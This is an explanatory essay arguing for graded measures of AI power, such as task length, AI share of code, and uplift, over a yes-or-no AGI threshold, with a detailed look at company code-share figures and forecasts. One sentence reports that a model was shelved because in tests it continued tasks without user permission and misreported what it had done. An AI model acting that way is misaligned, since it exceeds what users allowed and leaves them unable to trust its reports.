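# Graded measures of AI power as an alternative to a strong-AI threshold

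## Strong AI as a yes-or-no threshold, and the case for degrees

"Strong AI" and "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) are two names for an AI system that matches people across nearly all cognitive work. The philosopher John Searle used "strong AI" in 1980 to mean the claim that a suitably programmed computer has a mind, but forecasters who use the phrase today usually mean a level of ability and make no claim about minds. The physicist Mark Gubrud introduced "AGI" in 1997, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, and it caught on in the 2000s as a name for a system with the flexibility of a human mind, rather than one that only plays chess or labels pictures.

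Both terms mark a line that a system either has or has not crossed. A graded measure is a quantity or an ordered scale that shows how powerful AI is, whether below or above such a line. Examples are how long a task a system can finish, how much of a company's code it writes, and how much it speeds up research. The choice between a threshold and a graded measure made little practical difference while machines were far below people at nearly everything. It matters more in 2026, when the same system scores 98 percent on a set of research-level mathematics problems and 41 percent on a test built from office workflows.

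Forecasters like a threshold because a date is easy to ask for, average and compare with last year's. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND that language models largely drafted and people checked, shows how much the date depends on the wording. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate for a 50 percent chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform humans at every task, was 2047, down from 2060 in the 2022 survey. But for "full automation of labor", which many readers would take to mean the same event, the 2023 median was 2116, 69 years later.

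### The AGI clause

There is a stronger reason to set a threshold in a contract, since rights have to end at some moment. When Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI" technologies, and the partnership came to include a term under which Microsoft's commercial rights would lapse once AGI existed. Willison (2026) followed the wording over seven years in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. At first the only public definition was in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which described AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A court would struggle to apply that definition because it doesn't specify which humans, which work, or how much counts as "most".

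In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that, under a 2023 agreement, AGI would exist when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, lists this figure among definitions based on economic effect, alongside the 10 percent growth in world output proposed by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. So when the parties needed a concrete definition, they chose a quantity. Accountants can measure profit, but it is a poor stand-in for matching people at cognitive work because it also depends on prices, rivals and sales.

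The clause also required someone to decide whether AGI had been reached. Until October 2025, OpenAI alone had that power. Fortune (2025) described this as possible leverage over Microsoft, which had by then invested more than $13 billion and was reportedly worried about a premature declaration. Under the new deal, as OpenAI (2025) described it, an independent panel of experts would make the decision. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue until the panel verified AGI, while Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 regardless of what the panel found.

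In April 2026 the companies amended the deal again. Revenue payments now run through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). Dates and a sum of money now set the limits that used to depend on AGI, which the announcement does not mention. Willison read the quoted phrase as the end of the AGI clause, and the news site The Decoder reported that the clause was gone.

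### Whether AGI arrived in 2026

Four months later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched the company's model GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". Three days after that, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. Bauschard's *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (2026) points out that OpenAI made no official declaration, and the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) says that neither executive named a definition, a test or a threshold.

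The announcement came late by the definition that the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues had used in early 2026, when they argued in a comment in *Nature* that language models were already AGI. According to Erika Johnson's account for the University of California, they require breadth across domains such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning, and more than superficial performance in each, at the level of an individual person. A machine need not know everything, since no person does, and it needs neither a body nor superhuman skill. They sort the evidence into three tiers, with ordinary conversation and literacy at the bottom, then olympiad medals and doctoral-level problems, then revolutionary discoveries of the kind few humans ever make. Frontier models had reached the lower two tiers, and we credit people with general intelligence on less evidence.

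The charter's definition gives the opposite answer for the same systems. In *Do we already have AGI?*, written when Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were current, Benjamin Todd reads it as requiring that employers would rather hire the AI than a person for almost any job, a standard he found "clearly not reached". Astra is a stronger model. In *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, the Chinese commentator 吴 (2026) collected its scores: 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath, 59.3 percent on a test of complex professional tasks and 41.4 percent on the office-workflow test AutomationBench. Benchmarks don't measure performance in a whole job, so these scores can't settle whether Astra meets the charter's standard of "most economically valuable work", but they make it hard to say that it does.

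Defining intelligence by learning changes the verdict again. François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills on unfamiliar tasks, and his ARC-AGI tests are meant to measure this. In the 2025 competition, the best entry solved 24 percent of a private problem set that people find easy. On the newer ARC-AGI-3, where a system has to work out the goal of an unfamiliar environment, Astra scored 62.7 percent on the standard test software and 99.9 percent on software that preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next. Someone who had used this test as the threshold might have declared AGI in September. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, did not, because closed and predictable puzzles leave out the open-ended complexity of the real world, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

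Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, made this kind of comparison systematically. He tested one claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, against five families of definition and the position that the question has no yes-or-no answer. Of the five families, only the one based on task performance supported the claim. The claim failed under definitions based on levels of ability, psychological test batteries and learning efficiency, and it could not be settled under the economic definitions without evidence that machines were replacing labour. He chose the definitions and did the scoring alone, on evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts deserve little weight. The disagreement between the families is more reliable because they measure different things, so a new result can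 change one verdict without changing the others.

Chen and his colleagues concede that any exact threshold is arbitrary. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a discussion of their article by philosophers at Daily Nous, Daniel Story pointed out that the article starts from "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do" but later exempts machines from tasks that involve a body. Tim Maudlin objected in the same discussion that a large enough look-up table could produce all the right answers with no intelligence. His objection is serious if the question is what intelligence is, but it has much less force against a measure of power, since a look-up table that did an accountant's work would still do the work.

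The word "superintelligence" has since become even less tied to any test. Infobae's *¿La IA ya es de nivel humano?* (2026) reports that on September 29 President Trump signed an order that has federal agencies write "superintelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" but keeps, for now, the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence. Under that definition, a machine-based system that makes predictions or recommendations toward goals set by people qualifies.

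### What the definition did to advice in a wargame

Exercises that RAND ran in 2024 suggest that confusion over a label such as AGI can affect government decisions. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario in which the players, led by a simulated National Security Advisor, had to recommend a course of action to the US President. In the opening turn, intelligence agencies reported that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the next turn, a leading American AI company asked for direct government support on the grounds that it had crossed a performance threshold that it claimed represented AGI.

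Looking back on the exercises, Sarma and colleagues say that the players' recommendations "varied dramatically" with the definition of AGI and the assumed lead time. How much time players thought the government had also depended on what they took AGI to be. Players who thought AGI would give a lasting advantage to whoever reached it first wanted an aggressive response that would have meant bypassing the government's usual processes. Players who put safety risks first were willing to give up some advantage over China to reach an understanding with it.

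This was not a controlled experiment. The players seem to have brought their own definitions, and a person who already favours a race may also favour a definition that makes the race look winnable. But the players could not learn from "the firm has crossed the threshold" whether the system could run a cyberattack, do a month of research unsupervised or replace a ministry's analysts, and the advice should have depended on those facts. Participants in a policy discussion summarised by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) wanted this kind of information. They thought definitions drawn from benchmarks were poorly suited to strategic risk, and asked instead whether systems can automate substantial parts of research, operate on their own for long periods, or shape military outcomes.

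### The four parts of a graded measure

A usable graded measure needs a quantity, a comparison group, a scale and a stated consequence for each level. The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter partly meets these requirements. Its quantity is economically valuable work, its comparison group is "humans", and its scale has two values, depending on whether a system outperforms humans at "most" of that work. For seven years, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft attached a consequence to reaching AGI. Much of the trouble came from the parts that the definition left vague.

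"Better than a human" has no fixed meaning unless we specify which human, with what tools and how much time. Todd notes that beating people picked at random is not very interesting, because employers hire specialists. One of his readers added that a mathematician with pencil and paper is far more capable than one without, and even more capable with mathematical software.

Scales come in two main kinds. Ordered levels rank systems but don't measure the gaps between them, like the finishing order in a race. DeepMind's Levels of AGI, which ranks systems by performance and generality, is one example. Other scales use numbers whose ratios are meaningful. Richard Ngo's "t-AGI" compares a system with human experts who have a limited time *t* for the task, and eight hours is twice four. We can say that AI power doubled only if we use the second kind of scale, and even then the claim covers only the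 measured quantity, since doubling the hours need not double the profit or the danger.

Sarma and colleagues give two examples of linking a level of AI capability to its consequences: planners should revise any assumption that advanced AI is far off if AI systems complete several-week software projects on their own, or if they substantially automate more than half of AI research. Both levels are observable, and planners can act on them without deciding whether any system is AGI.

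A graded measure can track what AI is able to do or what people use it for. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages: a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; it is then deployed in widely used products and workflows; and finally it has measurable effects on productivity, labour markets or security. When American factories electrified, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, so the lag may be shorter for AI. Separating the stages resolves some disagreements, because a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 can both be right.

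OpenAI shelved the launch of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in late September because, Infobae reports, the model sometimes continued tasks without the user's permission in tests and did not always report correctly what it had done. The model would count toward a measure of AI capability but not toward one of public use. Safety rules have reason to depend on capability, since a dangerous system can do harm before it is on sale, whereas policy on jobs and schooling can mostly wait for evidence of use.

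### Newman's tests for a good milestone

Steve Newman, a programmer who writes about AI, addressed the practical side of this in 2023. In an early version of his essay, he argued for what he called spectrum measures, which produce a continuous number, because they show progress all the time rather than only once, as a pass-or-fail test does. The revised essay, Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones*, begins by describing a familiar cycle. Someone proposes a test they think only an intelligent being could pass, and someone else writes a program that passes it. Once people see how the program works, they decide that the test never required intelligence and start looking for a new one. Newman proposed four requirements to break this cycle.

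A milestone should be clear and easy to evaluate, and it should indicate real impact on the economy and society. It should concern what we want to know rather than an easily measured proxy. It should also rule out fluke solutions that satisfy its wording but not its purpose.

Doing well at chess or on the bar exam correlates with a wider skill in people, but this correlation did not hold for machines. Chess seemed to require reasoning, but a program could play it well by mechanically searching through possible moves and judging positions with some rules of thumb. GPT-4 could pass the bar exam by drawing on an enormous stock of memorised text, though it lacked the memory and reliable extended reasoning that legal practice demands.

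Newman's example of a fluke is *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, a book written by a program called Racter and published in 1984. It would have met the milestone of "the first published book by an AI", although the only real attraction of its 120 pages of odd little stories and dialogues was that a computer had written them. A fluke can meet any milestone of the form "an AI does X for the first time". A percentage is less sensitive to flukes because one lucky success hardly changes it.

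Percentages can also mislead, as Newman found with his favorite measure, the share of open issues in open-source software projects that an AI can resolve. These issues are publicly listed requests for fixes and improvements, ranging from a typo to years of expert work. The measure is clear, on a sliding scale, and tied to real work. But people will use the AI to resolve the issues it can handle, which removes them from the open list. The percentage could therefore stay low even as the AI improves.

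If today's AI can handle 300 of the 1,000 issues on a list, the measure is 30 percent. Once developers have used the AI to resolve those 300, it can handle none of the remaining 700, and the measure falls to zero. A better AI then arrives that could have handled 500 of the original 1,000. It can handle 200 of the remaining 700, so the measure is 29 percent, a point lower than at the start, even though the new AI can handle two thirds more of the original issues than the old one could. Newman calls such milestones "self-polluting". The same happens on freelance marketplaces, and in employment generally, as job descriptions shift toward work that machines cannot yet do.

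Newman's friend David Glazer suggested measuring the share of closed issues that an AI resolved without human help instead. In the example, that share would rise as it should. However, it measures use rather than the capability of a particular model, and Newman accepts it as a noisy, trailing indicator of what widely available tools are doing together. Keeping the old list of issues fixed would still measure capability, but solutions leak into training data over time, and the human maintainers who would have to judge the work cannot be kept the same.

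Newman judged that only two of his proposed milestones met all the requirements: getting top marks in the Putnam (a university mathematics competition) and doing the laundry in a stranger's house. The Putnam now looks doubtful even by his standards, because models can excel at contest mathematics and still do far worse at office work. He also recognized that a continuous measure can jump, making it work much like a pass-or-fail test.

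### The case for keeping one line

Todd, who denies that AGI has arrived, gives the best reasons for keeping the word and using it for human-level AI. He argues that an AI with narrower abilities than a person's is still a tool, and makes people more productive as other tools have. An AI that can do almost everything a person can adds to the supply of workers, or even resembles a new species, and could bring explosive growth or human disempowerment. On this view, the last abilities AI needs to reach the human level matter far more than the earlier ones did.

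Simple arithmetic supports him up to a point. If a project has ten equal parts and AI does eight of them instantly, people still have to do the other two, so each person can produce at most five times as much as before. If AI does nine, the limit is ten times. Once AI does all ten, human time no longer limits output. As the automated share rises evenly from 80 to 90 to 100 percent, the limit doubles and then disappears, so someone who watched only the share could be unprepared for the change.

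This shows that a complete bundle of abilities matters for a given project, but not that all projects need the same bundle. Todd's own list suggests they don't. He names six abilities to watch for separately, including automating coding, AI research and most remote work, and he thinks AI could automate AI research before it can do most other jobs. That would be a momentous threshold well short of "nearly all cognitive work". His argument supports several thresholds, each on its own scale, at least as well as it supports one.

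The claim that a single line is easy to communicate holds up better. Todd admits that the more exact alternatives are less catchy and that nearly all search traffic goes to "AI" and "AGI". Ministers, journalists and investors can all discuss when AGI will come, but few of them will ask about the 80 percent success rate on eight-hour tasks. People who use the term may not understand it, though. By Todd's figures, about one in ten members of the public knows what the letters stand for, and only 70 percent of people at the largest AI conference seemed to. Companies and governments that want to act together also need an event they can all point to, but Microsoft and OpenAI, which had lawyers, a shared interest and seven years, ended up coordinating on dates instead.

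Todd also argues that using the term AGI too early could weaken later warnings. If people hear that AGI is already here and see that life goes on much as before, they may conclude that it was never important and stop listening just before the systems he worries about arrive. Reserving the term for those systems would preserve its force only if prominent people didn't use it early, but the president of OpenAI and the chief executive of Nvidia both did so in September 2026.

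## Counting machine and human programming output

We can compare how much machines and people produce without deciding whether AGI has arrived. In *The Turing Ratio*, Masum, Christensen and Oppacher (2003) proposed a general way to do this by comparing performance on particular tasks. They thought the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversing with both, was of limited use for machines far above or below human ability. A pocket calculator would fail it, though calculators have been better than people at arithmetic for decades. In its simplest form, the Turing Ratio is the machine's performance at a task divided by a person's. It equals 1 when the two do equally well and keeps rising if the machine improves beyond that.

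Dividing one performance by another is easy when performance is a quantity such as pages translated per hour, but it isn't obvious what "twice as good at chess" would mean. For games, Masum and colleagues turned to pairwise comparisons, which chess federations use to rate players by their results against one another. Under the usual chess formula, a player rated 400 points higher than an opponent should score about ten times as many game points when they play each other. Ratings therefore give a ratio, though only of the players' results.

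The proposal also includes "task breadth", which weights each ratio by how often the task comes up and how much it matters, so a machine earns a high overall score by doing well at many common and important tasks. Another part, "intelligence amplification", is the benefit of computation relative to everything invested in it, including hardware and programmers' time. A machine that matches a person's performance at ten times the cost has a Turing Ratio of 1 but provides very little intelligence amplification.

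In their survey *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) considered this proposal incomplete. Its inventors wanted tasks that measure important abilities, allow several quite different strategies, and stay reproducible and relevant for a long time. They acknowledged that they had not worked out which tasks to use or how to weight them, and Legg and Hutter regarded these as among the central problems for any test of intelligence.

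Combining results from different tasks is difficult. Suppose a machine does four times as well as a person at one task and a quarter as well at another. With equal weights, its average ratio is 2.125, so the machine looks more than twice as good as the person. But if we divide the person's performance by the machine's, the average is also 2.125, and the person looks more than twice as good as the machine. A geometric mean removes the contradiction because it gives 1 both ways, but somebody still has to choose the weights.

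Programming became the favoured case partly because it seems to avoid this problem. Programmers' output comes in a common unit, the line of code, so we can add it up without averaging ratios across tasks. It is also unusually well logged, because software teams use version-control systems that record every change to the shared code, who submitted it and when. Software matters to most of the economy, and AI companies run on it too, so a machine that writes code can help to build its successor. But counting lines still involves a choice of weights, because it gives every line the same weight, whether the line sets the colour of a button or controls how a model learns.

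### Shares and ratios

The usual measure is the code share, the fraction of a specified body of code that AI wrote. The machine-to-human ratio is AI's output divided by people's output in the same unit. If the code share is *s*, the ratio is *s*/(1 − *s*), because people wrote the remaining 1 − *s*.

| Code share | Machine-to-human ratio | Ratio if the share is one point higher |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.33 | 0.35 |
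| 50% | 1 | 1.04 |
| 75% | 3 | 3.17 |
| 80% | 4 | 4.26 |
| 85% | 5.7 | 6.1 |
| 90% | 9 | 10.1 |
| 95% | 19 | 24 |

The percentage of code written by machines and the ratio of machine to human code contain the same information, but an error in the percentage changes the ratio far more when the percentage is high. If a company reports 50 percent and could be wrong by five points either way, the ratio lies between 0.8 and 1.2. With the same uncertainty around 90 percent, it lies between 5.7 and 19. A claim that machines write nine times as much code as people therefore requires a much more careful count than a claim that they write about as much. A phrase such as "more than 80 percent" implies that the ratio is above 4 but gives no upper limit.

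An average can also hide how AI and people divide the work. If AI writes all of nine web apps for a company and people write a tenth project of the same size, AI's share is 90 percent. The share is the same if AI writes nine tenths of each project. In the first case, the project people wrote might contain the algorithms the business depends on, and the share wouldn't show that.

The machine-to-human ratio is different from uplift, the factor by which AI raises what a person or team can produce. *A Test for Evaluating Performance in Human-Computer Systems* (2022) measures uplift by dividing the mean performance of people working with computers by that of a baseline, such as people working alone. In one of its demonstrations, programmers who used GPT-3, an early language model, were 1.27 times as fast. That result is compatible with almost any machine-written share of the code, because the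 programmers could have let the model write most of the lines and spent the time they saved on checking them.

### Which code to count

The broadest count includes every line that a person or a model writes, even in discarded drafts. If a model writes a 50-line function four times before the function passes its tests, this count credits the model with 200 lines, 150 of them from failed drafts, although the software is only 50 lines longer.

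Most serious discussion instead uses merged lines, which are lines added to a shared code base, usually after someone has reviewed them. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research uses this unit in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, counting only code that other employees might use or the company might deploy. This excludes abandoned drafts, but longer code still counts for more. Suppose a model and an engineer each build half of a program's features, and the model uses 300 lines while the engineer uses 100. The model's share is 50 percent by features and 75 percent by lines, so the ratio of machine to human output is 1 or 3 depending on the unit. Good engineers also delete code. Someone who replaces 1,000 tangled lines with 100 clear ones gets credit for only 100, or for minus 900 if the company counts net growth.

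Some teams count pull requests, which are bundles of changes that a programmer proposes for merging. Each bundle counts once, whatever its size. If AI submits 80 one-line corrections and people submit 20 changes of 500 lines each, AI has 80 percent of the pull requests but less than 1 percent of the lines. Lines are not obviously the better measure here. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's model Claude delivered more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. That is just under one fix per working day, so a count of fixes would match the engineer's estimate fairly well, whereas a count of lines could make the work look trivial if the fixes were short.

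Tickets are logged requests for a repair or a new feature. Closing one should mean that somebody got what they asked for, so tickets are closer to the purpose of the work than lines of code are. But they vary in size as much as the open issues that Newman wanted to use as a milestone, and people file different tickets as tools improve. Once repairs take almost no effort, people file tickets for minor flaws they used to tolerate. AI can close all of those and raise its share of closed tickets while doing no more of the older work.

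One-off scripts make the largest difference in practice. Programmers constantly write small programs to rename some files or plot a result, run them once and throw them away. Models are very good at writing these scripts, which rarely reach the shared code base. If a company merges 100 lines, 50 from AI and 50 from people, AI's share is 50 percent and the ratio of AI to human lines is 1. If AI also writes 400 lines of throwaway scripts and people write none, the merged code is the same, but AI has now written 450 of 500 lines, which raises its share to 90 percent and the ratio to 9.

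AI companies face a further difficulty because their models also produce text and code as training material. A model practising on programming problems writes huge numbers of solutions, and companies use models to generate synthetic data and practice environments for later models. If all of this counted, the machine-written share at any large AI company would be close to 100 percent whatever its engineers did. Redwood Research therefore counts only code of the sort that employees sometimes write or might otherwise have written. This test seems to me about right in spirit, though hard to apply.

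That test includes a web page for viewing experiment results, even if no one would have bothered to build it without AI, because employees do build such pages. It excludes practice environments that a model generates by the thousand.

Merged lines are probably the best of these units for tracking one company over time, since the records already exist and exclude most throwaway material. They are a proxy for the total speed-up, but Greenblatt, who thinks code share is a poor guide to productivity, still considers them worth tracking because they are easier to measure.

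### Who counts as the author

Suppose a programmer describes a function, Claude writes 100 lines, and the programmer rewrites 30 of them. A line-by-line count attributes 70 percent of the code to AI. A company that labels the whole contribution "AI-assisted" will report 100 percent. Someone who credits authorship to whoever decided what the function should do might say zero. Version-control tools usually credit a line to whoever changed it last, so a model that renames one variable throughout a program can become the recorded author of thousands of lines that someone else worked out.

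Taken literally, "code that a machine wrote" would include the output of compilers, the programs that translate a programmer's text into instructions for a processor. Hardly anyone writes those instructions by hand, so the machine share would have been close to 100 percent for decades. Companies reasonably leave compilers out, because a compiler makes many choices about how to run a program efficiently but none about what the program should do, and programmers read and edit their own text, seldom the compiler's output. A request to a language model in ordinary English leaves much more unspecified, and the model has to decide those details.

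The same reasoning excludes older autocomplete, which finished a name the programmer had begun to type. AI autocomplete, which can propose the next ten lines, is harder to place. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has said that he wrote his Nano Chat project with autocomplete but without agents, which carry out whole programming tasks by themselves. The project's code share could be high or low, depending on whether the suggestions he accepted count as his. The boundary with compilers may also shift if programmers someday keep and edit only their instructions and stop reading the code the model writes, because that code would then play much the same role as a compiler's output does now.

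### The companies' figures

Of the large companies, Google has the longest series of figures for the share of its code that AI generates. Thubron, in *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written*, reports 25 percent in October 2024, 50 percent in late 2025 and 75 percent in April 2026. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, described the first figure as the share of new code that AI generated and engineers then reviewed and accepted. As ratios of machine to human code, the three figures are one third, 1 and 3, so the ratio tripled in about a year and again in about half a year. Two more triplings would raise the share only to 90 and then 96 percent, so a chart of the share would flatten even if the ratio kept growing just as fast.

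Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, puts Claude's share of merged code at more than 80 percent in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of Claude Code, a tool that lets the model edit and run a programmer's files. If "low single digits" means 3 percent, the ratio of machine to human code rose from 0.03 to at least 4, an increase of about 130 times in 15 months. If it means 1 percent, the increase is nearly 400 times. The starting figure is too vague to calculate a growth rate with confidence.

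Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, gave a higher figure on a podcast, saying that Claude writes "90%-plus" of the company's code. The June report gives the leadership's estimate as more than 90 percent when scripts and experimental code are included. Covering the same report, Fortune (2026) reported the 80 percent figure and The Decoder put the 90 percent figure in its headline. The ratio of machine-written to human-written code is more than 4 using the first figure and more than 9 using the second.

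According to the report, Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote exactly 80 percent of it, the remaining fifth is about 1.6 times what an engineer merged in 2024, when people wrote almost everything. Engineers would then be writing more code by hand than in 2024, which is hard to reconcile with one employee's statement to the company that they had written none for about five months. Claude's true share may be well above 80 percent, or the remainder may include files that other tools generate. At a share of 87.5 percent, the human part would be back at its 2024 level. Anthropic's published figures don't show which explanation is right.

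Other companies describe their numbers in different ways, as Thubron's collection from spring 2026 shows.

| Company | Reported share | How the company describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20–30% | Code in its repositories and some projects "written by software" |
| Compass | 30–40% | New code that AI produces |
| Fubo | about 35% | Code completed with AI |
| Robinhood | about 50% | An estimate by its chief executive |
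| Airbnb | 60% | A figure from its chief executive |
| Snap | more than 65% | New code that AI generates |
| DoorDash | about two thirds | "Well north of half", according to its chief executive |
| Chime | 84%, up from 29% four months earlier | AI-assisted code, as a share of code shipped |

Thubron warns that the figures are not always comparable. Microsoft's wording, taken literally, describes all the code in its repositories, old and new. If a company with 100 million lines of human-written code adds 10 million lines this year, 80 percent of them from AI, then AI has written 80 percent of the new code but about 7 percent of the total. Chime's jump implies that its ratio rose about thirteenfold in four months. A change that fast more likely reflects a decision to give everyone the tools, or a broad definition of AI assistance, than a sudden improvement in the models.

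The companies report all these figures themselves. Google and Anthropic sell the models they are describing, and an executive who wants to look modern has an incentive to choose the broader count. Employees at AI companies may also use the tools more than their work requires, to learn them or to test the product. I would trust the trend in each company's figures more than the figures themselves, and I would trust a ranking of companies least.

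### The forecast of 90 percent

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in an interview that he expected AI to be writing 90 percent of the code within three to six months. In twelve months, he said, it might be writing "essentially all of the code", though programmers would still specify what the software was for and make the overall design decisions. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* puts the window for the first prediction at June to September 2025. Amodei didn't specify whose code he meant or how to count it.

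In September Amodei said that Claude was writing "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic, and that people had thought him wrong only because the company hadn't fired 90 percent of its engineers. Those percentages correspond to machine-to-human ratios of 2.3, 4 and 9, which range from a clear miss to a near miss. A month later he told Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether the model was now writing 90 percent of all Anthropic's code, Amodei said it was on many teams, but not uniformly. News articles reported the first answer without this qualification.

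Greenblatt's post for Redwood Research appeared a little over seven months after the forecast. He judged the prediction by Anthropic's own code, which he considered the charitable reading. He believed that AI wrote around 90 percent of merged lines on a minority of teams and roughly 50 percent across the company. If the count included all code that was at all useful, such as single-use scripts, he thought the share was probably closer to 90 percent than to 50. He concluded that the prediction had not come true, because people usually take "90 percent of the code" to mean something like merged lines.

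Greenblatt based his 50 percent figure on Amodei's public statements and on private conversations with Anthropic employees, so it is an informed estimate, not a measurement. He also tried to score Amodei's forecast. He took "three to six months" to mean a best guess of about four and a half months and a chance of about 65 percent within six, which left a 35 percent chance of the miss that occurred. Greenblatt estimated that he would have beaten this by a little over one bit, meaning that he would have given the miss slightly more than twice the probability, or just over 70 percent. He had predicted a miss but had not recorded a full set of probabilities, so the score is a reconstruction, and one bit is a modest win. He now expected the 90 percent mark to arrive 9 to 15 months after the original forecast, between December 2025 and June 2026.

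Anthropic's figure for May 2026 largely settles the argument about merged lines. Fourteen months after the forecast, the company put the share at more than 80 percent, and it used "more than 90 percent" only for the wider count that included scripts and experiments. Unless the share had fallen, it could not have been 90 percent across the company in October 2025. By this measure, Amodei's forecast was too early by at least eight months. Greenblatt's revised window may also have been slightly too early, since only one month of it remained.

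The new figure doesn't prove that 50 percent was right for October 2025, because 60 or even 70 percent could also have grown to 80 by May. But Greenblatt's estimate does not seem to have been too low. A straight line from 3 percent in February 2025 to 80 percent in May 2026 passes through 44 percent in October. If the ratio of machine to human output grew at a constant rate instead, the October share would have been about 29 percent. Real adoption may not have followed either curve, but both give a share below his estimate and far below 90 percent.

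Amodei has a better case on the wider count. If Greenblatt was right about the scripts, the share may have been close to 90 percent at about the time Amodei claimed success, and the leadership's later estimate is consistent with that. However, nobody has published measurements of this count over time, and a forecaster who chooses the unit after the deadline can make many wrong forecasts look right. The forecast is weakest if it is read as covering the whole software industry. In spring 2026, most of the companies in Thubron's list still reported shares between a third and three quarters, using their own definitions.

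Greenblatt had asked Anthropic to publish its number in a formal document, such as the system card that accompanies a new model, and to specify what it included. He was willing to believe precise claims in such documents because more people check them than check an executive's interview remarks. The June 2026 report partly met this request. It gave one figure for merged code and another for everything, and acknowledged that lines of code are an imperfect measure.

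## What the extra code is worth

If AI writes 90 percent of a team's code, the team merges ten times as much code as its people write. Its output is ten times what it was before AI only if people still write as many lines as they did then, and the code is worth ten times as much only if the AI's lines are also as valuable as theirs. Greenblatt, in the Redwood Research post on Amodei's forecast, guessed that a 90 percent share would make engineers less than twice as productive, because AI lets people easily generate a lot of code of very low value.

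A reader objected that this could be true only if the quality of merged code at Anthropic had fallen a long way, since good programmers are responsible for what they submit. The reader would have been surprised by a factor below 4. But well-written code can still matter very little. For example, an engineer might ask a model for a page of charts that two colleagues will open once. The merged code may be good, but nobody would have spent two days writing it by hand.

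Suppose a team used to write 1,000 lines of code a week. With AI it merges 4,000, of which AI writes 3,200 and people write 800. Two hundred of the AI's lines replace lines that people would otherwise have written. The other 3,000 are additional, and each is worth a tenth as much as an old line. If an old line counts as one unit of value, the team now produces 800 units by hand, 200 from the replacements and 300 from the additional lines, or 1,300 in all. The AI's code share is 80 percent and the team merges 4 times as many lines as before, but their value is only 1.3 times the old level.

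The change in value depends almost entirely on what the additional lines are worth. If they are worth half as much as the old ones, value is 2.5 times the old level, and if they are worth nothing, value is unchanged. The code share is 80 percent in every case, and version-control systems don't record what a line is worth.

### Marginal output

One way to estimate the AI's value is to ask what the team would lose without it. The AI writes 80 percent of the code, but a team that lost access to it would go back to writing 1,000 lines a week by hand. The team would therefore lose 300 of its 1,300 units, or 23 percent, and this loss is the AI's marginal output. The estimate assumes that people can go back to coding by hand, which may get harder once they are out of practice or no longer know the code.

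METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April about how much value AI added to their work. It asked how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, what fraction of the value they would have delivered without AI, and how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. The median answers implied that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. When METR asked how much faster AI made their tasks, the median was 3 times. We would expect speed to rise more than value if people use AI partly for jobs that weren't worth doing before.

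Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded. METR's own staff, who know how badly people judge their own speed-up, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

Marginal output can also mean what one more unit of AI spending would add, which a manager can compare with the output of one more programmer. Suppose the team in the example has five programmers, each costing $15,000 a month and producing 200 units a week by hand, and spends $2,000 a month on AI. The AI adds 300 units, or 150 for each $1,000, against about 13 for a programmer. But the 150 is an average over money the team has already spent. If another $2,000 would add only 20 units, because the team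 makes its most useful requests first, the next $1,000 of AI spending would add 10 units, and the team would do better to hire another programmer.

### Amdahl's law

Even if every extra line were useful, faster coding could raise total output only by a limited amount for someone who spends most of the week on other things. Amdahl's law, which comes from computer designer Gene Amdahl's 1967 argument about machines with several processors, gives the limit.

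Call the time a job took before AI 1. A share *p* of that time goes to work that AI makes *k* times as fast, so that part now takes *p*/*k*. The rest takes 1 − *p*, as it always did. The speed-up *S* is the old time divided by the new time:

*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*)

If coding is 30 percent of a programmer's job and 90 percent of the coding becomes instant, *p* is 0.27 and *p*/*k* is zero. *S* is then 1/0.73, or about 1.37. Making the last tenth of the coding instant as well would raise *S* only to 1.43.

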